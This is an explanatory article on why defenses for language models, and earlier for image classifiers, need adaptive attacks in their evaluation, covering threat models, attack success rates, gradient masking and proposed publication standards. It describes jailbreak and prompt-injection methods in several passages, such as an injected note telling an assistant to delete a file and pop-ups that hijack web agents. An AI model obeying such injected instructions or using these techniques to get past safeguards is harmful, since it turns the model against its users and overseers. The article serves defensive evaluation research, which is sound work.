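# Publication norms requiring adaptive attack evaluation for language-model safety defense papers

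## What an adaptive attack is and what a failed attack can show

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes with knowledge of the specific defense in place. The idea is old in computer security. It matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers try to keep those models from helping with crimes or obeying strangers' instructions, and researchers regularly publish new defenses for this purpose. Researchers usually support a new defense by attacking a model that uses it and reporting that most of the attacks failed. Many researchers argue that failed attacks are weak evidence for a defense unless the attacks were adaptive. Some of them have proposed publication norms, meaning rules or shared expectations about what a paper should contain, under which authors would try adaptive attacks on their own defense and report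 the results.

### What a defense paper claims

A safety defense is any method for stopping people from making a language model do harm. Some defenses use safety training, which changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behavior) so that it refuses harmful requests or ignores instructions it should not follow. For example, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes training that diverts the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that come before an answer, when they start to lead toward harmful text.

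A defensive prompt adds text to the model's input without changing its weights. Spotlighting, for example, uses special delimiters to separate trusted text from untrusted text and includes an instruction on how to treat each. A filter is a separate program that checks the model's input or output. PIGuard, for example, is a small classifier trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attack prompts. When such a filter flags something, the user gets a stock refusal. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes both defenses and is a re-attack study, meaning one that attacks defenses that have already been published.

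These defenses address two different threats. In a jailbreak, the user looks for an input that gets the model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and these turn the model against the user's intent. For example, one injection that Nasr and colleagues produced was a note claiming that company policy required the assistant to delete a certain file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also separates the two threats, placing jailbreaks under direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection in its own class.

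Papers on either threat usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack reaches its goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because the rate counts goals, not attacks. If a researcher sends fifty rewordings of one harmful request and one gets an answer, some papers count that request as a full success. Others allow only one try per request. The rate therefore means little to readers who don't know how attempts were counted.

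### Threat models and what the attacker knows

A claim that a defense works needs to specify the attacker it works against. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a checklist for research on image classifiers, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this specification the threat model and ask that it cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without it, they argue, nobody can say which experiment would contradict the claim. An attack that falls outside the threat model may reveal something useful about the system, but it does not refute the paper's claim.

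*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives its threat model in full. It studies web agents, which are models that click and type on websites on a user's behalf. The attacker tries to make the agent sign in on a fake page, grant a permission or download a file before the defense raises an alarm. The attacker may show a pop-up on a page the agent visits and reword it, but cannot change the user's task, the agent's weights or the defense. While preparing an attack, the attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. This limit is an attacker budget, a cap on the queries, computation, money or human time an attacker may use.

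Attackers also differ in their access to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's scores for each possible next word or only the finished text. The scores help because they show whether a failed attempt came close. A defense that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

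An attacker can know a defense's design without having the weights. The adaptive attacker in Zhang and colleagues' work, for example, has no weights but knows what the defense takes as input, how its prompts are worded and what rule it uses to decide. Security researchers assume by default that attackers know the design, an assumption called Kerckhoffs' principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the system falls into enemy hands, and cryptographers have since published their algorithms and hidden only the keys. The principle is largely practical, because designs leak and a leaked design is much harder to replace than a leaked key. The assumption is realistic for a defense described in a published paper, since the attacker can read the paper.

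The principle still allows small secrets. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector. Data Sentinel checks a suspicious text by instructing a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text. By the same reasoning, it may keep the key hidden but must work against an attacker who knows about the check.

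### Static test sets, generic algorithms and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a defense is with a static test set, a fixed collection of attack prompts that people wrote before the defense existed or without regard to it. Everyone can run the same prompts, so results are easy to compare. But according to Nasr and colleagues, those prompts worked against some earlier model when they came out, and many developers design their defenses with such examples in mind. Attacks from the test set may then have a low success rate because the defense was designed around examples like them.

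Many papers go further and run a published attack algorithm. A common choice is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for a short string that makes the model comply when attached to a harmful request. It takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, roughly 256,000 queries, to tune a string of 20 tokens, the word fragments that models process. GCG is not an adaptive attack, even though it responds to the model under attack, because its objective stays the same whichever defense is in place. If a filter blocks gibberish, for example, GCG run unchanged will keep producing gibberish, and its failure will mainly show a limitation of GCG rather than the strength of the filter.

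An adaptive attacker instead works out why the defense would stop existing attacks and changes the attack accordingly. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, they fed each filter's confidence score back into the search, so that it favored prompts that evaded the filter and still influenced the model behind it. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the pop-up after each failure, using the defense's responses. Across ten defense configurations for agents that see only screenshots, the rewritten pop-ups got the agent to complete the attacker's action 91.87% of the time on average. Human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system by hand, often in an organized contest, is also adaptive to the extent that the participants learn about the defense.

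Some authors now run adaptive attacks on their own defenses. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents that use software tools, includes an adaptive attack by genetic algorithm with a stated budget of 200 evaluations per test case. The attack generator receives a description of the defense and a summary of its visible behavior, such as which tool calls it blocked. This attack may not be strong, because an automated generator working from a written description may miss an idea that would occur to a specialist.

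Carlini and colleagues treat resistance to an attacker unaware of the defense as a bare minimum that suggests nothing about later attacks. This seems right for a claim of robustness, but static prompt sets are still useful because if old prompts get through, the defense has failed and no stronger test is needed. Nasr and colleagues also grant that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. A paper can reasonably test only known prompts if it claims, including in its abstract, only to stop those prompts.

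### Why a measured success rate is a lower bound

A defense is robust if no attack within the threat model succeeds. One working attack therefore disproves robustness, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, writes of computer security in general that people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation would let them declare an arbitrary system secure. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the best an experiment can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

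Random samples are adequate for ordinary reliability testing but not for testing against an attacker. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A fault that rare may be tolerable if the only danger is accident, but an attacker searches for the one failing input and then uses it repeatedly.

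Let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on request x and 0 if it fails. The risk that matters is the maximum of s(a, x) over every attack the threat model allows, averaged over all test requests. Researchers can take the maximum only over the attacks they tried. This cannot exceed the maximum over all allowed attacks, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate.

Suppose a researcher tests a defense on 100 harmful requests. Attacks A and B each succeed on 20 of them, including 5 on which both succeed. The average success rate is 20%. But an attacker can use A on one request and B on another, and at least one of them succeeds on 20 + 20 − 5 = 35 requests. The per-request worst case is therefore 35%, and Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of figure. A year later, someone studies the defense and builds attack C, which succeeds on 90 requests. The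 worst case is now at least 90%, and could be 100% if A or B succeeds on each of the ten that C misses. The model has not changed, so the two earlier figures badly understated the risk even though they were counted correctly.

Real measurements show the same gap between average and worst case. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran two jailbreak attacks on 100 requests under many settings. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewording a request in response to the target's replies. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a code and then sends the request in that code. The last column gives the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeded.

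| Attack and target model | Settings tried | Mean | Best single setting | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The Llama row is the most worrying. A paper that reported only the mean would make the model look nearly immune, but the attack succeeded on 43 of the 100 requests under at least one setting. Even that 43% comes from varying the settings of one generic attack, so it is not an upper bound on how often an attack built for that model would succeed.

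Some of the rise from left to right comes from trying more often. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when p is 1%, 90 attempts bring the chance to about 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, sent each one to Llama 2 7B fifty times with no jailbreak and a high randomness setting, and counted a success on 83% of the requests. They also found that many of the requests were not really harmful, so the figure is better evidence of how repetition raises the success rate than of how unsafe Llama is. A rate from repeated attempts is still a valid lower bound, since a real attacker can repeat too, but a rate from one try and a rate from fifty are bounds for attackers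 who make different numbers of attempts.

False successes invalidate the lower bound that an attack's measured success rate provides. Researchers mostly use software to judge whether a response is harmful, and the results can depend heavily on the method. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and scored the replies in two ways. A judge that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases counted 96.0% as successes, while a language model following detailed scoring instructions counted 2.7%. On one target model, 31 of 50 replies had just translated the request back into English. A judge that misses real successes does less damage, because the bound becomes looser but is still valid.

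A failed attack is evidence about the attacker that was tested. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds against nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent draws, standard statistics would put this attacker's success rate below about 1 in 5,000, with 95% confidence. That is far better evidence than a static test set could give. But the bound would not apply to someone who found a way to make the model write out the secret in a form the filter does not recognize, because they would be drawing from a different set of attacks.

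A mathematical proof can establish a lower bound on a defense's robustness, which a failed attack cannot. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where available, but they found that most proofs in image classification worked only for networks built with the proof in mind and covered only small changes to particular test images.

### How strongly a norm can bind

The asymmetry that makes failed attacks weak evidence can also make rules grow stricter over time. Herley warns that security advice tends to accumulate, because a new attack can always justify another precaution, while no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary. Requirements on papers could grow in the same way, since reviewers can always ask for one more attack. A stated threat model and budget give authors a defined point at which to stop testing.

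Norms also differ in strength and can be divided into four levels. Advice leaves the decision with the author. The 2019 checklist is advice, and Carlini and colleagues even tell readers not to follow it mechanically. A duty to report requires authors to disclose what they did. Maple and colleagues propose such a duty for jailbreak research, under which authors would list the settings they tried and give the mean, best and combined success rates. An author who had tried very little could comply by saying so. A criterion for reviewers tells them to count a missing or weak adaptive attack against a paper, though other merits may outweigh it. A condition of acceptance means the conference rejects any defense paper without the required evaluation, whatever its other merits.

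The two stronger forms depend on someone being able to check compliance. A reviewer can see in a few minutes whether a paper states a threat model and a budget, but will find it much harder to tell whether the authors really tried to break their own defense. Attacks often fail because the researcher made a correctable mistake in applying them, and from the outside such a failure looks the same as a successful defense. To find the mistake, a reviewer usually needs the paper's artifacts (the code, weights, data and scripts behind its results).

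## How image-classifier research came to ask for adaptive attacks

Before language models came into wide use, researchers on image classifiers had found that weak attacks could miss the flaws in a defense. From 2018 they re-attacked published defenses in batches, wrote guidance for testing new ones and built a shared benchmark. Within about three years, adaptive attacks went from rare to nearly universal in defense papers. But many of those attacks were still too weak to expose the flaws, and a top security conference's 2024 program included a paper with mathematically impossible results.

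### A threat model with exact limits

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. With images, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice, so the usual threat model allows the attacker only small changes. The attacker may raise or lower each pixel value, measured here on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most a fixed amount, ε. Researchers usually set ε to 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and to 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

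These limits give worst-case robustness an exact definition. A classifier f is robust on a test image x with correct label y if f(x′) = y for every image x′ whose pixels are all within ε of the corresponding pixels of x. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images on which it is robust. A program can check whether an attack succeeded by measuring the change to the image and comparing the classifier's output with y, whereas someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

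Real attackers don't have to keep their changes small, and Carlini and colleagues call the threat model that assumes they do "highly limited". They still defend it, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

Computing robust accuracy exactly usually takes too much computation, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the allowed range. It uses the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, reduces any total pixel change larger than ε to ε, and repeats. The researcher counts an image as robust if PGD finds no misclassified version of it. Since a better attack might find one, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure.

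### Gradient masking

PGD follows a model's gradients to find inputs that fool it, much as a walker in fog looks for a hilltop by always stepping uphill. If the slope is cut into flat terraces, the walker stops on level ground before reaching the top. Gradient masking has the same effect on an attack, because it makes the gradients useless for finding the model's errors but leaves the model about as easy to fool as before.

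*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this was. It examined the defenses at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attackers, except two that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the remaining nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within each paper's own threat model. One of the seven was a statistic for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers had not meant as a defense. But the study covered every eligible paper from the conference, so the result does not come from picking easy targets.

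Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most tiny changes to the pixel don't change the row, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. The designers wrote a special attack to handle this and reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's answer but a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. They named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), and it reduced accuracy to 0%.

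The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack. The new attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model weaker. The original results already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure, because adversarial examples made for a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker who knows everything about a model should never do worse than one who does not.

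Randomness can mask gradients too. Another defense randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers dismissed a stronger attack that would account for many of these random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

They listed five warning signs of masking:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
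- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger ε does not raise the success rate.

They also wrote that any defense paper must include an attempt at an adaptive attack, which they defined as an attack constructed after the defense is completely specified. If the designers later change the defense, they need a new attack.

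### The 2019 checklist

A year later, nine researchers, including Athalye and Carlini, turned these lessons into the checklist introduced in the previous section. They included each item because following it would have revealed the flaw in several broken evaluations they knew of. They reserved the top category for severe flaws, which can completely invalidate a paper's claims.

| What the authors of a defense should do | Error it catches |
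|---|---|
| State a precise threat model in which the attacker knows how the defense works | A claim that no experiment could contradict, or that depends on a secret design |
| Run adaptive attacks on the whole defense, with an objective that suits it | An attack that fails only because it suits other defenses, or that misses part of the system |
| Release the trained model and source code | Subtle mistakes that a short paper hides |
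| Report accuracy when nobody is attacking | Robustness gained by ruining or rejecting ordinary inputs |
| Check that many-step attacks beat single-step ones, that a larger ε helps the attacker, and that accuracy falls to random guessing at very large ε | A faulty attack, or one that has got stuck |
| Plot attack success against ε, up to the point where every attack succeeds | An attack that fails even with no limit on its changes |
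| Check, image by image, that adaptive attacks beat all others | Gradient masking |
| Describe every attack and its settings | An attack that stopped too early or used weak settings |

Some items take authors very little work, such as running the attack with no limit on how much it can change the image. Without a limit, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so any attack that fails under those conditions has a bug. Releasing code takes more work but saves others a great deal of time. In the 2018 study, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing them.

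### Thirteen defenses that already had adaptive attacks

Authors responded to this pressure. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To test whether the newer defenses were robust, they selected thirteen from recent meetings of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. They chose defenses that each clearly illustrated a different idea, and they reported on all thirteen, whatever the outcome.

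Better attacks pushed the accuracy of all thirteen defenses well below the original figures, though not always to zero. The designers of twelve confirmed the results. The sample was chosen for variety and not at random, so it does not give a failure rate for the whole field. The results are still strong evidence that the presence of an adaptive attack in a paper was little indication of how robust the defense was.

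Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks, and concluded that the problem was how designers tested their defenses. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Others stopped testing too early. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, which deliberately spoils the gradients. Its designers tested it with gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and with attacks carried over from other models, and reported 50.0% accuracy when they added adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% by smoothing the gradient, averaging it over 20,000 random points near the image.

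Complicated attacks also tended to fail. One defense rejected images that were either too sensitive to random noise or too hard to push into another class. Its designers attacked it by optimizing a sum of four objectives, which a search was unlikely to satisfy all at once, and their code left out a standard step of PGD. A simpler attack succeeded. It produced an image that the model confidently misclassified, then moved it toward the original until it passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the defense detected none of the attacks.

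The most instructive failure came from a team that seemed to Tramèr and colleagues to have done everything right. The team's defense gave each class its own detector, which had to approve any image the classifier put in that class. The team's adaptive attack first fooled the classifier, then tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors. But an attacker only needs to satisfy the detector for the class the classifier has chosen, so most of the effort was wasted. Correcting this lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

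### The objection that checklists invite box-ticking

A checklist may lead authors to tick boxes instead of thinking about how an attacker would beat their defense. Carlini and colleagues anticipated this and called the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They thought some useless defenses would probably satisfy every item, and pointed out that some of the strongest defenses, including adversarial training, did not.

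The objection is correct when people treat passing a checklist as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe a trend of using the five warning signs from 2018 as a sufficient test for gradient masking. But the signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues cautioned when they published them. The defense with one detector per class had a similar problem. Its designers adjusted the attack's objective to suit the defense, as the checklist requires, but they adjusted it wrongly, and only someone who had worked out what the attacker needed could see the mistake.

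A checklist is much better at finding faults in an evaluation than at showing that there are none. If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, something is almost certainly wrong with the evaluation, and a reviewer can ask for an explanation without being able to build a better attack. But passing every check shows only that the common mistakes are absent. Publication rules can reasonably require authors to report these checks, as long as nobody treats passing them all as proof of robustness.

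### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) noticed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. They blamed the lack of a reliable test that needed no tuning for each defense, so they built one called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that automatically shrink their steps when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is a black-box attack that uses random search instead of gradients.

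Using varied attacks matters because a single attack can fail badly. For example, a very confident model can have gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero. On one such CIFAR-10 model, PGD left accuracy at 79.67% with the usual measure of error, but reduced it to 41.16% with a measure that ignores how confident the model is.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one model, and for that model its result was within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, including 8 for which it was more than 30. Most of the others lost only a few points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, not as the ultimate attack.

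*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made that minimum public through a leaderboard on which the organizers run AutoAttack themselves. To get a verified entry, designers must have a public paper and share the trained model with the organizers. An earlier site, RobustML, relied on volunteers to submit attacks on listed defenses, and too few did. RobustBench avoids this problem by giving every entry a baseline test, and it also lists the result of any outside attack that does better.

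The organizers had to exclude three kinds of model to keep the test reliable: those whose gradients are mostly zero, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimization each time they classify an image. Such designs often stop standard attacks without improving robustness. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for eligible models. For one version of k-Winners-Take-All, the designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack measured 18.50%. The black-box part of AutoAttack had worked much better than the gradient-based parts, which is one of the warning signs from 2018. The organizers restarted the black-box attack 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when this pattern appears.

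No standard attack can replace an adaptive one, because designers can build a defense around any attack they know in advance. Tramèr and colleagues state this as an informal theorem that for any proposed attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. Even honest researchers who try many ideas and publish the one that scores best on AutoAttack will tend to select defenses that happen to exploit its weaknesses. Four of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study were also tested with AutoAttack, which only partly broke two that the tailored attacks broke completely.

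In 2020, before AI agents could read a defense's code and write an attack for it, Tramèr and colleagues went further and argued that no automated tool could ever do this work. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well AI systems can exploit image defenses on their own. If these systems become good at it, authors will have less excuse for a weak evaluation, but each attack will still have to fit the defense it targets.

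### Defenses that adapt while running

Some designers turned to test-time defenses, which RobustBench excludes. These defenses run an optimization on each image as it arrives, either to clean the image or to adjust the model. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of them, six of which had appeared at main conferences. The reported robustness of all nine was too high. Four did worse than the same model without the defense, and the slowest took 518 times as long to classify an image.

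In one of these failures, the designers misused AutoAttack. They ran it on the plain model and then tested the defended model on the resulting images. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so most of the supposed attacks were unaltered. In a rerun of this test, the defended model scored 60.9% and the plain one 53.9%. When Croce and colleagues instead carried over the most damaging changes they could find, including those that had not fooled the plain model, the defended model scored 52.2%, slightly worse than the plain model.

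Another team argued that adaptive attacks on their defense were infeasible because the gradients were too hard to compute. An attack using only a rough approximation of the gradient cut accuracy from 34.5% to 5.6%.

Croce and colleagues added steps to the 2019 checklist for such defenses. Authors should test the defense with strong attacks made against the plain model, use black-box attacks to check that the defense improves on the plain model, and attack the whole system with white-box methods. If the gradients fail, they should try several approximations. If the defense is random, they should average over the randomness or fix it during the attack. They should also build an attack specific to the defense and check that it beats the generic ones. In two of the nine papers, the specific attack had failed to do so.

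### Impossible results at a security conference

By 2024 this advice was up to six years old. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes two papers that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference, accepted despite the advice.

The 2024 defense paper reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ε of 0.5, which is impossible. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every test image into the same solid gray, with every pixel at 0.5. The classifier then cannot tell the digits apart. Whichever digit it answers, it will be right for only about one image in ten, because the ten digits appear in roughly equal numbers. Robust accuracy is accuracy against the best attack, so it cannot exceed about 10% for any model or defense. The argument does not apply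 at the usual ε of 0.3, because a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so the digit stays visible.

The 2019 checklist contains this argument. The designers had plotted accuracy against ε, as the checklist recommends, and a reader who remembered the gray image could have seen from the plot that the figure was impossible. They also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one. When Carlini raised this, they answered that the defense removes noise from images. But even then, leaving the images unchanged would have lowered accuracy more than the attacks they used.

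The designers had tested their defense with BPDA, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had published for attacking such defenses, but had applied it in the wrong place. Carlini broke the defense by changing that one line of the evaluation code. The designers then added a component that the paper had not described, and Carlini broke this version with another one-line change, because the code had left BPDA out where it was needed. Carlini broke a third version, which had extensive further changes, by disabling a single line.

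The 2023 paper contained an even plainer error. It reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time at an ε of 2.5, but pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other.

One critic singled out these two papers because they were bad, so they do not show how often reviewers make such mistakes. But readers can check the impossible figures themselves without relying on Carlini's attacks. Carlini suggests that the reviewers lacked either expertise or time. The cases also support using checklists, since a reviewer who applied the item on very large ε could have caught both errors without running any code.

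### Image defenses in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers suggest that designers of image defenses know the norm well but do not always meet it. The evidence comes from a handful of cases rather than a conference-wide review like the one in 2018.

*CLIPure* (2025) presents a defense that cleans an image's internal representation in several small steps before classifying it. In an appendix, the designers cite the 2018 definition of an adaptive attack and themselves disclose a mistake in the earlier tests. Each cleaning step uses a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, but the test code had left out the software setting needed to compute it. The omission caused accidental gradient masking, which hid how vulnerable the defense was.

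*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a team that improved on a broken defense and tested the new version only with the attack that had broken the old one. That attack was no longer adaptive under the 2018 definition, because the defense had changed.

Standard tests are also now used for some of what adaptive attacks were meant to do. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the 2019 checklist's advice to use adaptive attacks, use a diverse set of attacks and verify that they have converged, then presents AutoAttack as the popular response. AutoAttack helps with diversity and convergence but is not adaptive. Substituting it does little harm in that paper, which is about privacy and proposes no defense against adversarial examples. A defense paper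 that made the same substitution would leave out adaptive attacks, which are the most important test.

*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) is more pessimistic. It says that even robustness to small image changes remains largely unsolved and that many defense evaluations still lack rigor. The works it cites on this point date from 2017 to 2020, so it is better evidence of what experts believe than of how recent papers perform.

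Some of the remaining difficulty is practical. Many newer defenses clean images with diffusion models, which remove noise over many random steps, and an exact gradient must be computed back through every step. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that limited memory and unstable random results still make these defenses hard to test. It proposes a way to compute exact gradients with less memory, which would let more researchers run a proper adaptive attack.

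## What the standards proposed for language models ask of authors

According to Nasr and colleagues, most designers of language-model defenses did not follow the advice from image research, and by 2025 their use of adaptive attacks was worse than in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. In 2025 and 2026, several groups published research papers proposing standards for defense papers. These groups have no power over what conferences accept, so their proposals are advice or, at most, a suggested duty to report. Some proposals concern how hard authors attack their own defense, while others concern only how accurately authors measure the result, which they can do even when the attack is very weak.

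### Why the image standards need changes

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. Two of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped write the guidance for image classifiers.

An attacker trying to make an image classifier give a wrong label may change each pixel by at most ε, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak may type anything to get a harmful answer, and nobody has formally defined "harmful." The limit made sense for images because the correct label depends on the input. Replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label, so it is not an interesting attack. Bomb-making instructions are unacceptable whatever the user typed, so the input has no natural limit. Without a limit, it is also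 unclear what counts as a successful attack. For example, a user who supplies a harmful paragraph and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful text but exposes no real weakness.

Strong attacks are also harder to find for language models than for image models. PGD alters an image in many tiny steps, but a text attack must replace whole tokens, and no formula measures harm. Attack programs therefore usually optimize for a substitute goal, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to help. In 2025 people were still better than these programs at finding the worst inputs, so defenders could not automatically generate strong attacks to train or test against.

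Defenses are also hard to evaluate. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, and no single test measures how useful a general-purpose model remains with a defense in place. Companies update their models without announcing it, so researchers cannot be sure of reproducing an earlier result.

The argument is weaker for prompt injection. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's goal there is often clear, and a program can check whether an agent sent an email it should not have. But the attacker can still write anything, and a good test needs a realistic environment for the agent.

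Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper say whether it studies a real-world vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, and that readers judge it accordingly. For scientific work, they favor narrow, formal problems like robustness within ε. They also discuss the opposite view, that researchers left such toy problems behind because they are finally working on real ones. To the argument that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks because some outputs are unacceptable in any context, they reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless.

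### Attacking one's own defense

Nasr and colleagues base their advice on re-attacking twelve published defenses. They warn against relying on fixed attack sets, because defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Automated attacks give better evidence, but they consider surviving these attacks necessary but not sufficient, and they advise designers against treating any such attack as the target to beat.

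Under the proposed standards, academic authors should spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, because they are often in the best position to know its weaknesses. They should also make the defense easy for others to attack, for example by releasing the code and providing a simple way to send it prompts. The proposed standards for companies go further and include human red-teaming in which the attackers receive details of every defense in the system.

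"Some time" could mean an afternoon, and authors have little incentive to break their own defense, since a broken defense is hard to publish. The request to help outsiders is more useful, because outsiders have no stake in the defense and anyone can check whether the code is available. Nasr and colleagues are firmer about claims than about procedures, writing that future work on defenses must consider stronger attacks to make convincing claims of robustness.

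Other groups have proposed similar standards. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) asks designers to test against existing and adaptive attacks, across a range of user tasks and injected instructions, and to show that the model keeps its general abilities. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt-injection defenses, recommends using attackers that learn from the defense's responses while the defense is still in development. It also recommends testing on several benchmarks as standard practice, because defenses that did well on one often failed on another. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims".

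Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) give an example of following this advice in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. They designed a filter that uses a language model to rewrite an agent's tool outputs without any suspected instructions. They then attacked it in three stages on part of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of tasks and injected goals for agents. Existing attacks never succeeded. Templates that disguised the instruction as trusted metadata raised the success rate to 12.5%, and a language model that knew about the defense and revised its attacks over ten rounds raised it to 30%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that defense-aware attacks should be standard. However, their abstract reports "perfect security" on four public benchmarks, which a hurried reader could take to mean that the filter also withstands defense-aware attacks.

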